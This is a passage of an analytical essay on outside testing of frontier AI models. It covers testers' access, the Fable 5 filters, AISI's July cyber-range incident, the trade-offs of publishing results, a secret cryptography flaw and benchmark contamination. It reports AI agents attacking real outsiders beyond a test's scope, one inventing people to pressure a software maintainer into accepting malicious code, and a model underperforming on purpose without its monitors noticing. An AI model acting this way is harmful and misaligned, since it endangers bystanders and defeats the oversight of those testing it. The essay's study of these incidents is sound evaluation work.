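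Publishing a report also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. The day after Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card, it issued several corrections. One removed an Opus 4.6 quotation that the card had attributed to Mythos Preview. Another updated the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report.

A reader then noticed that Mythos Preview had the highest score, 80%, on a chart labelled "Dishonesty rate", though the title and surrounding text suggested that the chart showed honesty. A chart about hallucination, a model's habit of making things up, seemed to have the same problem. The reader asked Opus 4.6 to look for problems with the card's charts, and it flagged both. These were probably labelling errors, but the first made the most honest model look like the least honest, and Anthropic's own checks had missed it.

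Even hostile reviews of a developer's report can be useful. *Anthropic Fable*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, compares the company's publicity to a circus showman's and says the Mythos Preview card was easy to pick apart. The blogger found the later Fable card more internally consistent. Anthropic may have learned from its critics, or it may just have had more time.

But readers can only catch errors that are visible in the report. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did.

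Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that that search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material to share with METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Readers could not have learned from the July announcement that a fourth case existed.

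## What access outside testers get and how it changes their findings

Nobody outside Anthropic could have searched those transcripts. Outside testers get only the access a developer agrees to give them, and two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model because their access differed.

### How the terms affect the result

The copy of a model that testers examine may differ from the one customers use. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a copy from some point before release. If a developer keeps training a model after handing over a snapshot, the findings may be out of date by launch.

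The copy may also have its safeguards on or off. If they are on, testers learn what an ordinary customer could get from the model. Testing without them shows what someone who stole the model, or a customer with a good enough jailbreak, could get.

Some testers can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which can change the meaning of a result. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack bystanders during a difficult security exercise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra often considered in writing what the exercise covered, then attacked targets outside it anyway. Anyone who saw only the attacks might have concluded that the model had misunderstood its instructions. Full records also matter for ordinary capability scores, because AISI has found cheating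 in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and an automated check for a hidden string doesn't show how the model got it.

Access to more than a model's text output can make a measurement more precise. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A black-box tester has to ask the question repeatedly and count the right answers, and after 100 tries the estimate will often still be off by four or five percentage points. A tester who can see the probability the model gives to each option gets the 30% from a single try. This helps much less on a cyber range, where an attack has many steps and no single probability covers them all.

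Deeper access can also reveal abilities that a model isn't showing. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internals of open-weight models and uncovered harmful behaviour that tests of inputs and outputs had missed. Finding hidden abilities is probably the best reason to want white-box access, because OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors detecting it.

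Documents from the developer help testers interpret a model's behavior. For example, the developer's standing instructions to the model may explain why it won't answer a question. METR once got a written assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance gives competitors almost no information, but the tester has to trust that it is true.

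Charnock and colleagues think testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tools or rerun tests that went wrong. A cap on the number of requests has a similar effect, and McFadyen and colleagues showed that a small token budget does too.

The right to publish determines whether the public hears about a finding the developer dislikes. It may also affect the work, since a tester who needs the developer's approval for every draft may start writing with its reaction in mind.

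Better access in one respect doesn't necessarily make up for limits in another. Internal documents are little use to a team with no time to read them. Even a complete description of the training data may not expose a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. But seeing the model's probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period, because the team needs fewer tries to get a precise answer.

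### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help them comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. It doesn't define this in concrete terms, except for stating that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues tried to fill the gap with three levels:

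| | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | black-box access to several snapshots and a helpful-only version; visible reasoning; filters on or off | topics in and out of the training data; standing instructions; list of safeguards and how well they work; statements about internal tests | at least 20 business days |
| Level 2 adds | probabilities for each word; retraining on the tester's own data; the filters' responses | deployment settings; detailed methods of internal tests | at least 20 business days |
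| Level 3 adds | full view of the internals; retraining in ways the tester designs; direct access to the filters | breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts | more than 20 business days |

They suggest level 1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, level 2 for a big jump in capability, and level 3 when the decision to release depends on the result. By that standard, Astra and Mythos Preview would each have needed at least level 2.

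Outside testers now mostly get level 1 access to the model, but often less time than level 1 calls for. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less, about a quarter of the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given testers more than 20 business days. Developers have occasionally provided parts of level 2 access, such as word probabilities and some retraining. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, with details of how they worked. But as of January, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

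These judgements rely on public information, so some private arrangements may give testers more access. Arrangements also don't always fit a single level. For example, METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic came close to level 3 for time and documents but didn't reach level 1 for access to the model.

Charnock and colleagues argue that the leading companies could offer level 2 now. The main objection is security. Word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and a tester who learns how to get past a filter could leak the method. The researchers reply that testers can work at the developer's offices or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers, and that auditors in other industries routinely handle secrets. This reply is convincing for word probabilities, which companies have provided before. It is less convincing for a helpful-only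 model with strong cyber skills, because the interface protects the model from theft but not misuse. But level 1 already includes such a model, so this risk is little reason to stop at level 1.

A developer may keep changing a model during the 20 days required for a thorough test, so the findings can apply to a version that nobody will use.

### The terms testers get in practice

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, made the first American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. By the end of that year, the American and British institutes had published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The agreements didn't prevent publication, although they made no provision for public transparency.

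On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced that it had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson describes the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

NIST says developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments and further assessments after release. NIST's announcement doesn't specify how long CAISI gets with a model, or whether a developer can review the findings before anyone else sees them.

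Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that it was also unclear what standards CAISI would apply. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wanted CAISI to publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". NIST has since taken down the press release. By June, Gizmodo was reporting that CAISI would probably continue its evaluations but might not be able to share the findings with the public.

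AISI's access is voluntary too. Its partners include Google DeepMind, which signed an expanded research agreement in December 2025, and Microsoft, whose collaboration began on the day CAISI announced its new agreements. AISI has also tested monitors that customers never encounter, which AI companies use internally to watch their own models.

The EU's position is different because Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, request access to a general-purpose model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. This power doesn't guarantee access before launch, and in May the EU apparently still didn't have access to Mythos Preview.

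| Tester | What it gets | Time | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | not in NIST's announcement | joint reports in 2024; in doubt from June 2026 |
| AISI | unreleased models; cyber filters off; written reasoning in at least some tests | under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5; four days for GPT-6.2 Astra | publishes scores and methods |
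| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | internal records and interviews, but no unreleased model | eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
| EU AI Office | access on request under the AI Act | no fixed period | must protect trade secrets |
| Users of the public interface | released model with safeguards on | no deadline, but only after release | free to publish |

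Testers with the most freedom to publish tend to have the poorest access. AISI is the main exception.

### Claude Fable 5 and the model that answered for it

Independent testers found in June 2026 that a model's public interface may reveal little about what the model can do. Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with filters that screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes several organisations' attempts to measure the model before Anthropic withdrew it.

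In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts in place of the model being tested. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, only a separate log recorded the switch, so testers had to search it to learn which model had answered. Testers who used the API got a refusal instead, and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

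The share of tasks that Fable 5 didn't answer itself varied enormously:

| Test | Refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests of useful work) | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long practical tasks) | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had access before the launch and still met the filters.

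When a share *f* of tasks goes to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, the blended score is (1 − *f*) × *F* + *f* × *O*, where *F* is Fable 5's success rate on the tasks it handles and *O* is Opus 4.8's success rate on the others. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the score is only (1 − *f*) × *F*.

Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on the GPQA Diamond science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filters flagged. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. If the filters flagged the same questions both times, Opus 4.8 accounts for the 37.6-point difference, which is about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score.

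The two scores also show that Fable 5 was still very good at science, and that its 94th place reflected how often the filters flagged questions. Opus 4.8 got 37.6% of the questions right, so the filters must have flagged at least that share. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4%, and to reach 55.56% overall it must have got at least 89% of those right.

An average over many subjects can hide these differences. The two ways of counting gave 75.14% and 74.92% on the overall Vals Index, presumably because few of its questions involved the filtered subjects.

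Agents' Last Exam reports a separate score for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, and the composite score was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. The separate score is the fairer measure of Fable 5, but it leaves out many scientific tasks because the filters had removed them.

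The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The foundation wouldn't hand over its secret questions on those terms. Like developers, testers have secrets to protect, since a leaked question can ruin a benchmark.

The Batch argues that bypassing the safeguards wouldn't settle how capable Fable 5 was, because the result would describe a version the public couldn't use. That is right for someone deciding whether to buy the model. But someone judging how dangerous it would be if it were stolen needs results without the safeguards, and learns nothing from a test in which the filters block nearly every cyber question. Ideally, a tester would publish scores with and without the safeguards, along with the refusal rate. Even the buyer's score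 might not stay accurate for long, because Anthropic could adjust its filters at any time.

### AISI's July incident

AISI could avoid these difficulties because it had Mythos 5 with the cyber filters off. In late July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools.

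In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. In the most serious case, described in AISI's incident report, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

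Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are less reliable than they look because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Agents could reach the internet from AISI's test environment without breaking out of it. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agents to have no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in some correctly described tasks too. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing.

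AISI published a summary and a technical report that named the models and gave the number of actions for each. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which hosted the software project, about the incident and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left there. AISI also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

AISI's tighter rules require staff to justify internet access for each test. The new live monitoring is meant to be able to block an agent's actions during a run. AISI also committed to doing extra checks that the intended solution works and to auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) set the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

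The incident is a weak argument for denying outside testers access to models without safeguards. The four incidents Anthropic found in its own records also involved models without cyber safeguards, in evaluations that a single outside partner had built, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own internal tests. Testing without safeguards needs strong containment wherever it takes place. Keeping the filters on might have prevented some of the July attacks, but AISI couldn't then have measured what the models could do.

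Better containment can make a test less realistic. For the September test of Astra, Souly and colleagues had other language models simulate every tool and response from the outside world, so Astra couldn't reach a real network. Astra attempted complete attacks on outside software projects more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. But it may have detected that the environment was simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this could explain some of the behaviour.

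AISI also replayed the July exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were simulated, for reasons that didn't hold up. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. That seems sensible, because Mythos 5 targeted real people in July.

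### Who tests first

On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the office of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

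A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before its partners got the models. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The White House did not publicly reply to Politico or Bloomberg, and neither it, OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to Reuters, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

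Anthropic had apparently complied already. It hadn't given AISI its new Mythos 5.1, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Anthropic described the model as available only to a set of American organisations, though it was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model to AISI.

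If a new model can break into classified networks within hours, as Senator Warner said of Mythos, the US government has good reason to want its own weaknesses fixed before more people get the model. The July incident would have given officials another reason for caution, although the one who spoke to Politico didn't mention it. But AISI is a close ally's testing body, and a few days' head start would at most let it find problems sooner.

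Testing in sequence also takes time that developers are reluctant to give. If American agencies used all 30 days in the June executive order, and AISI then took the EU Code's 20 business days, a model would spend about 58 days in testing. A developer in a hurry would presumably cut AISI's time. The two governments could instead test at the same time, as they did with o1 in 2024. Their institutes had agreed to share access to models when they became partners that April.

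The White House reversed its request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Trump's representatives and the two companies didn't immediately comment on this either. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls the reversal a big win for Britain, whose government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation.

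The reversal allows companies to share models but doesn't oblige them to. OpenAI, at least, did so the following month with GPT-6.2 Astra.

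## Whether publishing tests and results helps attackers more than defenders

When AISI published its scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, criminals could read them as easily as hospital managers could. How much harm publication might do depends on whether a tester publishes a score, a description of its method, the test tasks, or the flaws and exploits that the model found. An exploit would be far more useful to an attacker than a score.

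### What each kind of publication gives away

Suppose a tester has a new model attack a mock hospital network, and the model takes over the network in four of ten attempts. During these attempts, it finds a previously unknown flaw in a real records program that the tester had installed there.

| What the tester publishes | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score, four out of ten | a reason to choose this model | a reason to spend money on security soon |
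| The method: tools, budget and attempts | settings that are known to work | a way to check the score and compare it with others |
| The tasks: the mock network itself | somewhere to practise, or to train a model | a way to test other models and security software |
| The flaw in the records program | a way into every hospital that runs it | a repair, once the maker has written one |

Publishing the score helps defenders more than attackers. A criminal who has the model can try it on real targets and soon learn how good it is, whereas most hospitals can't run a test like this. A criminal who can't get the model gains even less from the score. In April only about 50 companies could use Claude Mythos Preview, so most criminals who read AISI's results couldn't use the model. Publishing the July assessment of Kimi K3 was riskier because anyone would soon be able to download the model, but it probably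 saved criminals only some experimenting.

Describing the test method reveals a little more. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when its tokens ran out, and a criminal could conclude that a bigger token budget would improve results. The prompts and software that let a model work as an agent are more sensitive, because someone could use them against a real network. A tester can describe its settings without releasing that software.

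The danger of publishing a test task depends on what the task imitates. A faithful copy of a particular power station's network would show an attacker much of how the real one is laid out, while a practice network built from well-known weaknesses would reveal little that a security course doesn't teach.

People can use hacking tasks with automatic scoring to train a model to hack better, as well as to test how well it hacks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Defenders can use the same tasks to train models that find and repair weaknesses, so publishing them may still be worthwhile.

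An exploit for an unpatched flaw is the most dangerous item on the list, because it works immediately and the attacker doesn't need the model that found it. Irregular therefore had good reason to give only a general description of the flaws that Astra found.

So the case for secrecy generally gets stronger further down the table. There are exceptions. For example, an exploit for a flaw that nearly everyone fixed years ago is less dangerous than a copy of the power station's network.

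### What software security learned about disclosure

Security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish a flaw. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the details come out after the maker has written a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If a maker does so, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If the 90 days pass without a fix, it normally publishes the details.

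The deadline exists because a software maker that expects no publicity has little reason to release a patch quickly. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

But disclosure also attracts attackers. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks increased gradually after a flaw became public and spiked when a maker patched a previously secret flaw. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, which can reveal the flaw, and the patch protects only the people who install it.

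In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined how far these lessons apply to AI. They argue that publication helps attackers less if attackers would have learned the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if they have the resources to look for a solution, and if an effective one exists and is easy to distribute. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence because makers can usually write a patch and send it to everyone over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers can't assume that publishing their own work will also favour defence.

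The flaw in the hospital records program passes most of these tests once a patch exists. The score has to be judged differently, because nobody can eliminate a model's capability with a patch. A developer can add safeguards to its model or withdraw it, but another developer's model may soon match it, as GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it. The weaknesses that such models exploit are spread over millions of networks, with no single maker responsible for repairing them.

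A capability score therefore has no equivalent of the day a patch comes out. Attackers will always be able to find badly defended networks, but keeping the score secret indefinitely wouldn't make those networks safer. Their owners need time and money to improve them, and few will spend either without a warning. A short delay makes sense if officials or software makers are using it to repair something in particular. After that, withholding the score mostly deprives defenders of that warning.

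### After AISI's Mythos results

In its April post on Mythos Preview, AISI recommended ordinary security measures to organisations: regular security updates, access controls, secure configuration and comprehensive logging. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC-run scheme that helps organisations protect themselves against common attacks, and to a joint post with the NCSC on how defenders could use frontier AI and prepare for it.

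The advice had to be general because a score on a mock network can't show which of a business's own systems are weak. The NCSC's later warnings are broad too. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment.

Investigators would find it very hard to establish whether AISI's post caused any particular attack. A criminal who read it and decided to try AI would leave no trace of that decision on the victim's network, and victims often don't even know how an attacker got in. If no attack were traced to the post, that would therefore be only weak evidence that publishing it did no harm.

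Benefits are almost as hard to trace. If a bank tightened its security that spring, or a regulator told banks to do so, the reason might have been AISI's results, the alarming results Anthropic had already announced, or the extensive news coverage.

The post's contents are better evidence. AISI gave scores, budgets, numbers of attempts and the main limits of its tests. It linked to a paper that described the range more fully, but the range was a simulation and the post contained no exploit for a real product. A criminal probably couldn't have done much with this that they couldn't have done after reading Anthropic's announcement. Defenders got confirmation from a tester that wasn't selling the model. On balance, publishing the post probably helped defenders, although nobody has a good way to measure how much.

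### A secret flaw in the internet's cryptography

In December 2026, companies and governments had to decide what to say about discoveries much more dangerous than a test score. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

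Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

The companies disclosed that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and didn't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST. They didn't name the affected algorithms, explain their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They had also restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

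The result of this capability test was itself a flaw. The companies said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly to learn what the models can do and partly to find weaknesses early, which gives defenders time to act.

On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers could examine this work, unlike the secret findings, and within days they had judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Anthropic could publish it safely because it was theoretical and nobody could use it to break into anything.

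Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed to journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

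### What outsiders worked out

Within hours of the NSA's announcement, experts were trying to identify the affected algorithms from the wording of its guidance. They mainly suspected P-256, a widely used standard for elliptic-curve cryptography. In this kind of cryptography, each user has a secret number and a public key calculated from it, and an attacker must calculate the secret number from the public key. For a 256-bit curve like P-256, the best publicly known method of doing this on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps.

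In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, concluded on 2 December that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He had noticed that the NSA told operators to check for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, which included P-256 without naming it. The NSA also listed several other methods that mostly rely on curves of about the same size. It did not list RSA, an older system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and it still allowed RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes in some places.

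He also inferred that the attack would work on an ordinary computer. The news came from AI companies, and a quantum attack would have been a serious threat only if someone had also made great progress in building a quantum computer, which the NSA hadn't mentioned.

Ryan Hurst, in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), was less confident. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the same choices whether or not there was a new attack. The security researcher Nadim Kobeissi similarly objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier, as summarised in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). Both are right that the list alone is weak evidence of a new attack.

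On 3 December, Schneier (2026) added a note to *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* saying that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken". The same day, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Visitors to a site that still depended on such a key would see a full-page warning.

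Chrome's plan is probably the best public clue. Google gave websites just over three months to replace their certificates, which will be a nuisance for many of them, and Hurst's objection doesn't explain the hurry. But Google didn't say that anyone had broken P-256, and it may have been acting cautiously on the same hints as everyone else.

Even if P-256 is affected, the word "broken" leaves a great deal open. As Bruce Schneier pointed out, cryptographers use it differently from other people. They call a system broken if an attack takes noticeably fewer steps than it should, even when the attack is still hopelessly slow. Imagine an attacker who can carry out a billion billion steps a second:

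| Steps needed | Time to find one secret key |
| --- | --- |
| 2¹²⁸ | about 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | about 14 days |
| 2⁶⁴ | about 18 seconds |

A cryptographer could describe P-256 as broken in any of the last three cases, but only the last two would worry a bank. The public statements don't show which case is closest to the truth, or what an attacker needs besides the public key. As int08h's post points out, an attack that requires many signatures from one device would be much less alarming than one that requires only the public key.

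### The price of saying so little

In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes increasingly dire online speculation about the undisclosed details of the research, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery and wrote on 2 December that it was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to posts collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Valsorda had drawn a much narrower warning from the NSA's list. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the government's advice and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency.

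Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that Bitcoin, which uses a different 256-bit elliptic curve, was at a two-year low by 3 December. Some holders may also have taken precautions. Tsai quotes a report that four wallets untouched since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 coins to newer, more secure address formats.

NIST, which is responsible for America's civilian cryptography standards, did little to calm people. In a statement on 3 December, it expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and told organisations to move to them faster. Christopher Soghoian criticises it for naming no affected algorithm and apparently not addressing the private disclosures. He worries that organisations will rush the upgrade without the years of planning and testing that went into repairing software that couldn't handle the year 2000. Rushing could cost more than a planned move and take important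 systems offline.

Still, defenders didn't need the details of the attack to protect themselves. The maker has to know where an ordinary bug is before fixing it, but in this case replacements already existed. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything.

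Early warning was particularly valuable because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that some data will become readable too soon if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to replace the old cryptography exceed the years until someone can break it. A hospital that must protect records for ten years and needs four years to switch is already late if a practical attack is eight years away. Announcing only that a weakness exists may lead the hospital to start sooner or work faster.

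That announcement also helps attackers, because foreign laboratories now know that a search for such weaknesses can succeed. But the companies could hardly have persuaded everyone to hurry without giving some reason, and they argue that laboratories outside the United States can do this research too.

Withholding the method therefore seems right, because publishing it would have helped attackers enormously and most defenders very little. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. An organisation with thousands of systems needs to know which to replace first, and by 3 December anyone reading Schneier's blog or Google's announcement had a plausible guess. If the guess was correct, secrecy mainly kept the name from people who don't follow cryptographers online. If the weakness extends to algorithms that nobody had guessed, secrecy may still have offered some protection.

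Project Zero's practice suggests a middle course. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team has announced the maker, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. It publishes no technical details at that stage. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed less, since they named no algorithms and set no date for publishing the rest. A 90-day deadline would be unreasonable for cryptography built into equipment all over the world, but the companies could reasonably promise to review the secrecy on a particular date.

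### When publication spoils the test

Publishing the tasks has a drawback even if they would teach an attacker nothing. Copies spread across the internet and end up in developers' training data, so a later model may have memorized the answers.

This contamination can raise a score substantially. If a model has memorized the answers to a share *c* of the tasks and can solve a share *p* of the others, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. A model that would score 40% without contamination scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% if it has memorized the answers to a fifth of the tasks. A precaution that applies at 50% would then apply to this model, even though its ability is below the threshold. The inflated score could also hide that a newer, uncontaminated model is more capable.

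In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks. One reason was that the leading models it tested could reproduce the original repair, or specific details of the problem, for some tasks. A model that remembers a repair may not be able to make a similar one in unfamiliar code.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the same pattern, because V4 fell much further behind on the secret PortBench than on two public benchmarks. Contamination could explain the gap, but PortBench also tests a different skill and might be harder for V4.

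Testers can separate the two explanations by writing new tasks that closely match the old ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench used a similar approach, although its newer flaws may not have been exactly as hard to exploit as the old ones.

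Using secret tasks prevents most contamination, but only if they stay secret. To test a closed model, a tester usually has to send the tasks through the developer's servers, where the developer may keep a copy. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 for this reason. A tester can also lose control of its tasks if it lets the company whose model it is testing pay for them.

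### The dispute over FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at first solved less than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%.

Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and it admitted it should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

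The following April, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, which scored about 10%. The drop isn't proof of cheating, because OpenAI had used more computing power in December, the released model was a different version, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. No public evidence established that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but outsiders had no good way to rule it out, even though the benchmark had been kept unpublished to prevent that doubt.

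Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on these 50, outsiders would have reason to suspect contamination. However, 50 problems can reveal only a large difference, because a model able to solve 25% of such problems would often score six points too high or too low by chance.

### Secret tasks and published results

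The FrontierMath dispute was about who had seen the problems and who knew about the arrangement. Epoch could have kept every problem secret and still disclosed who had paid for them, who could read them and on what terms.

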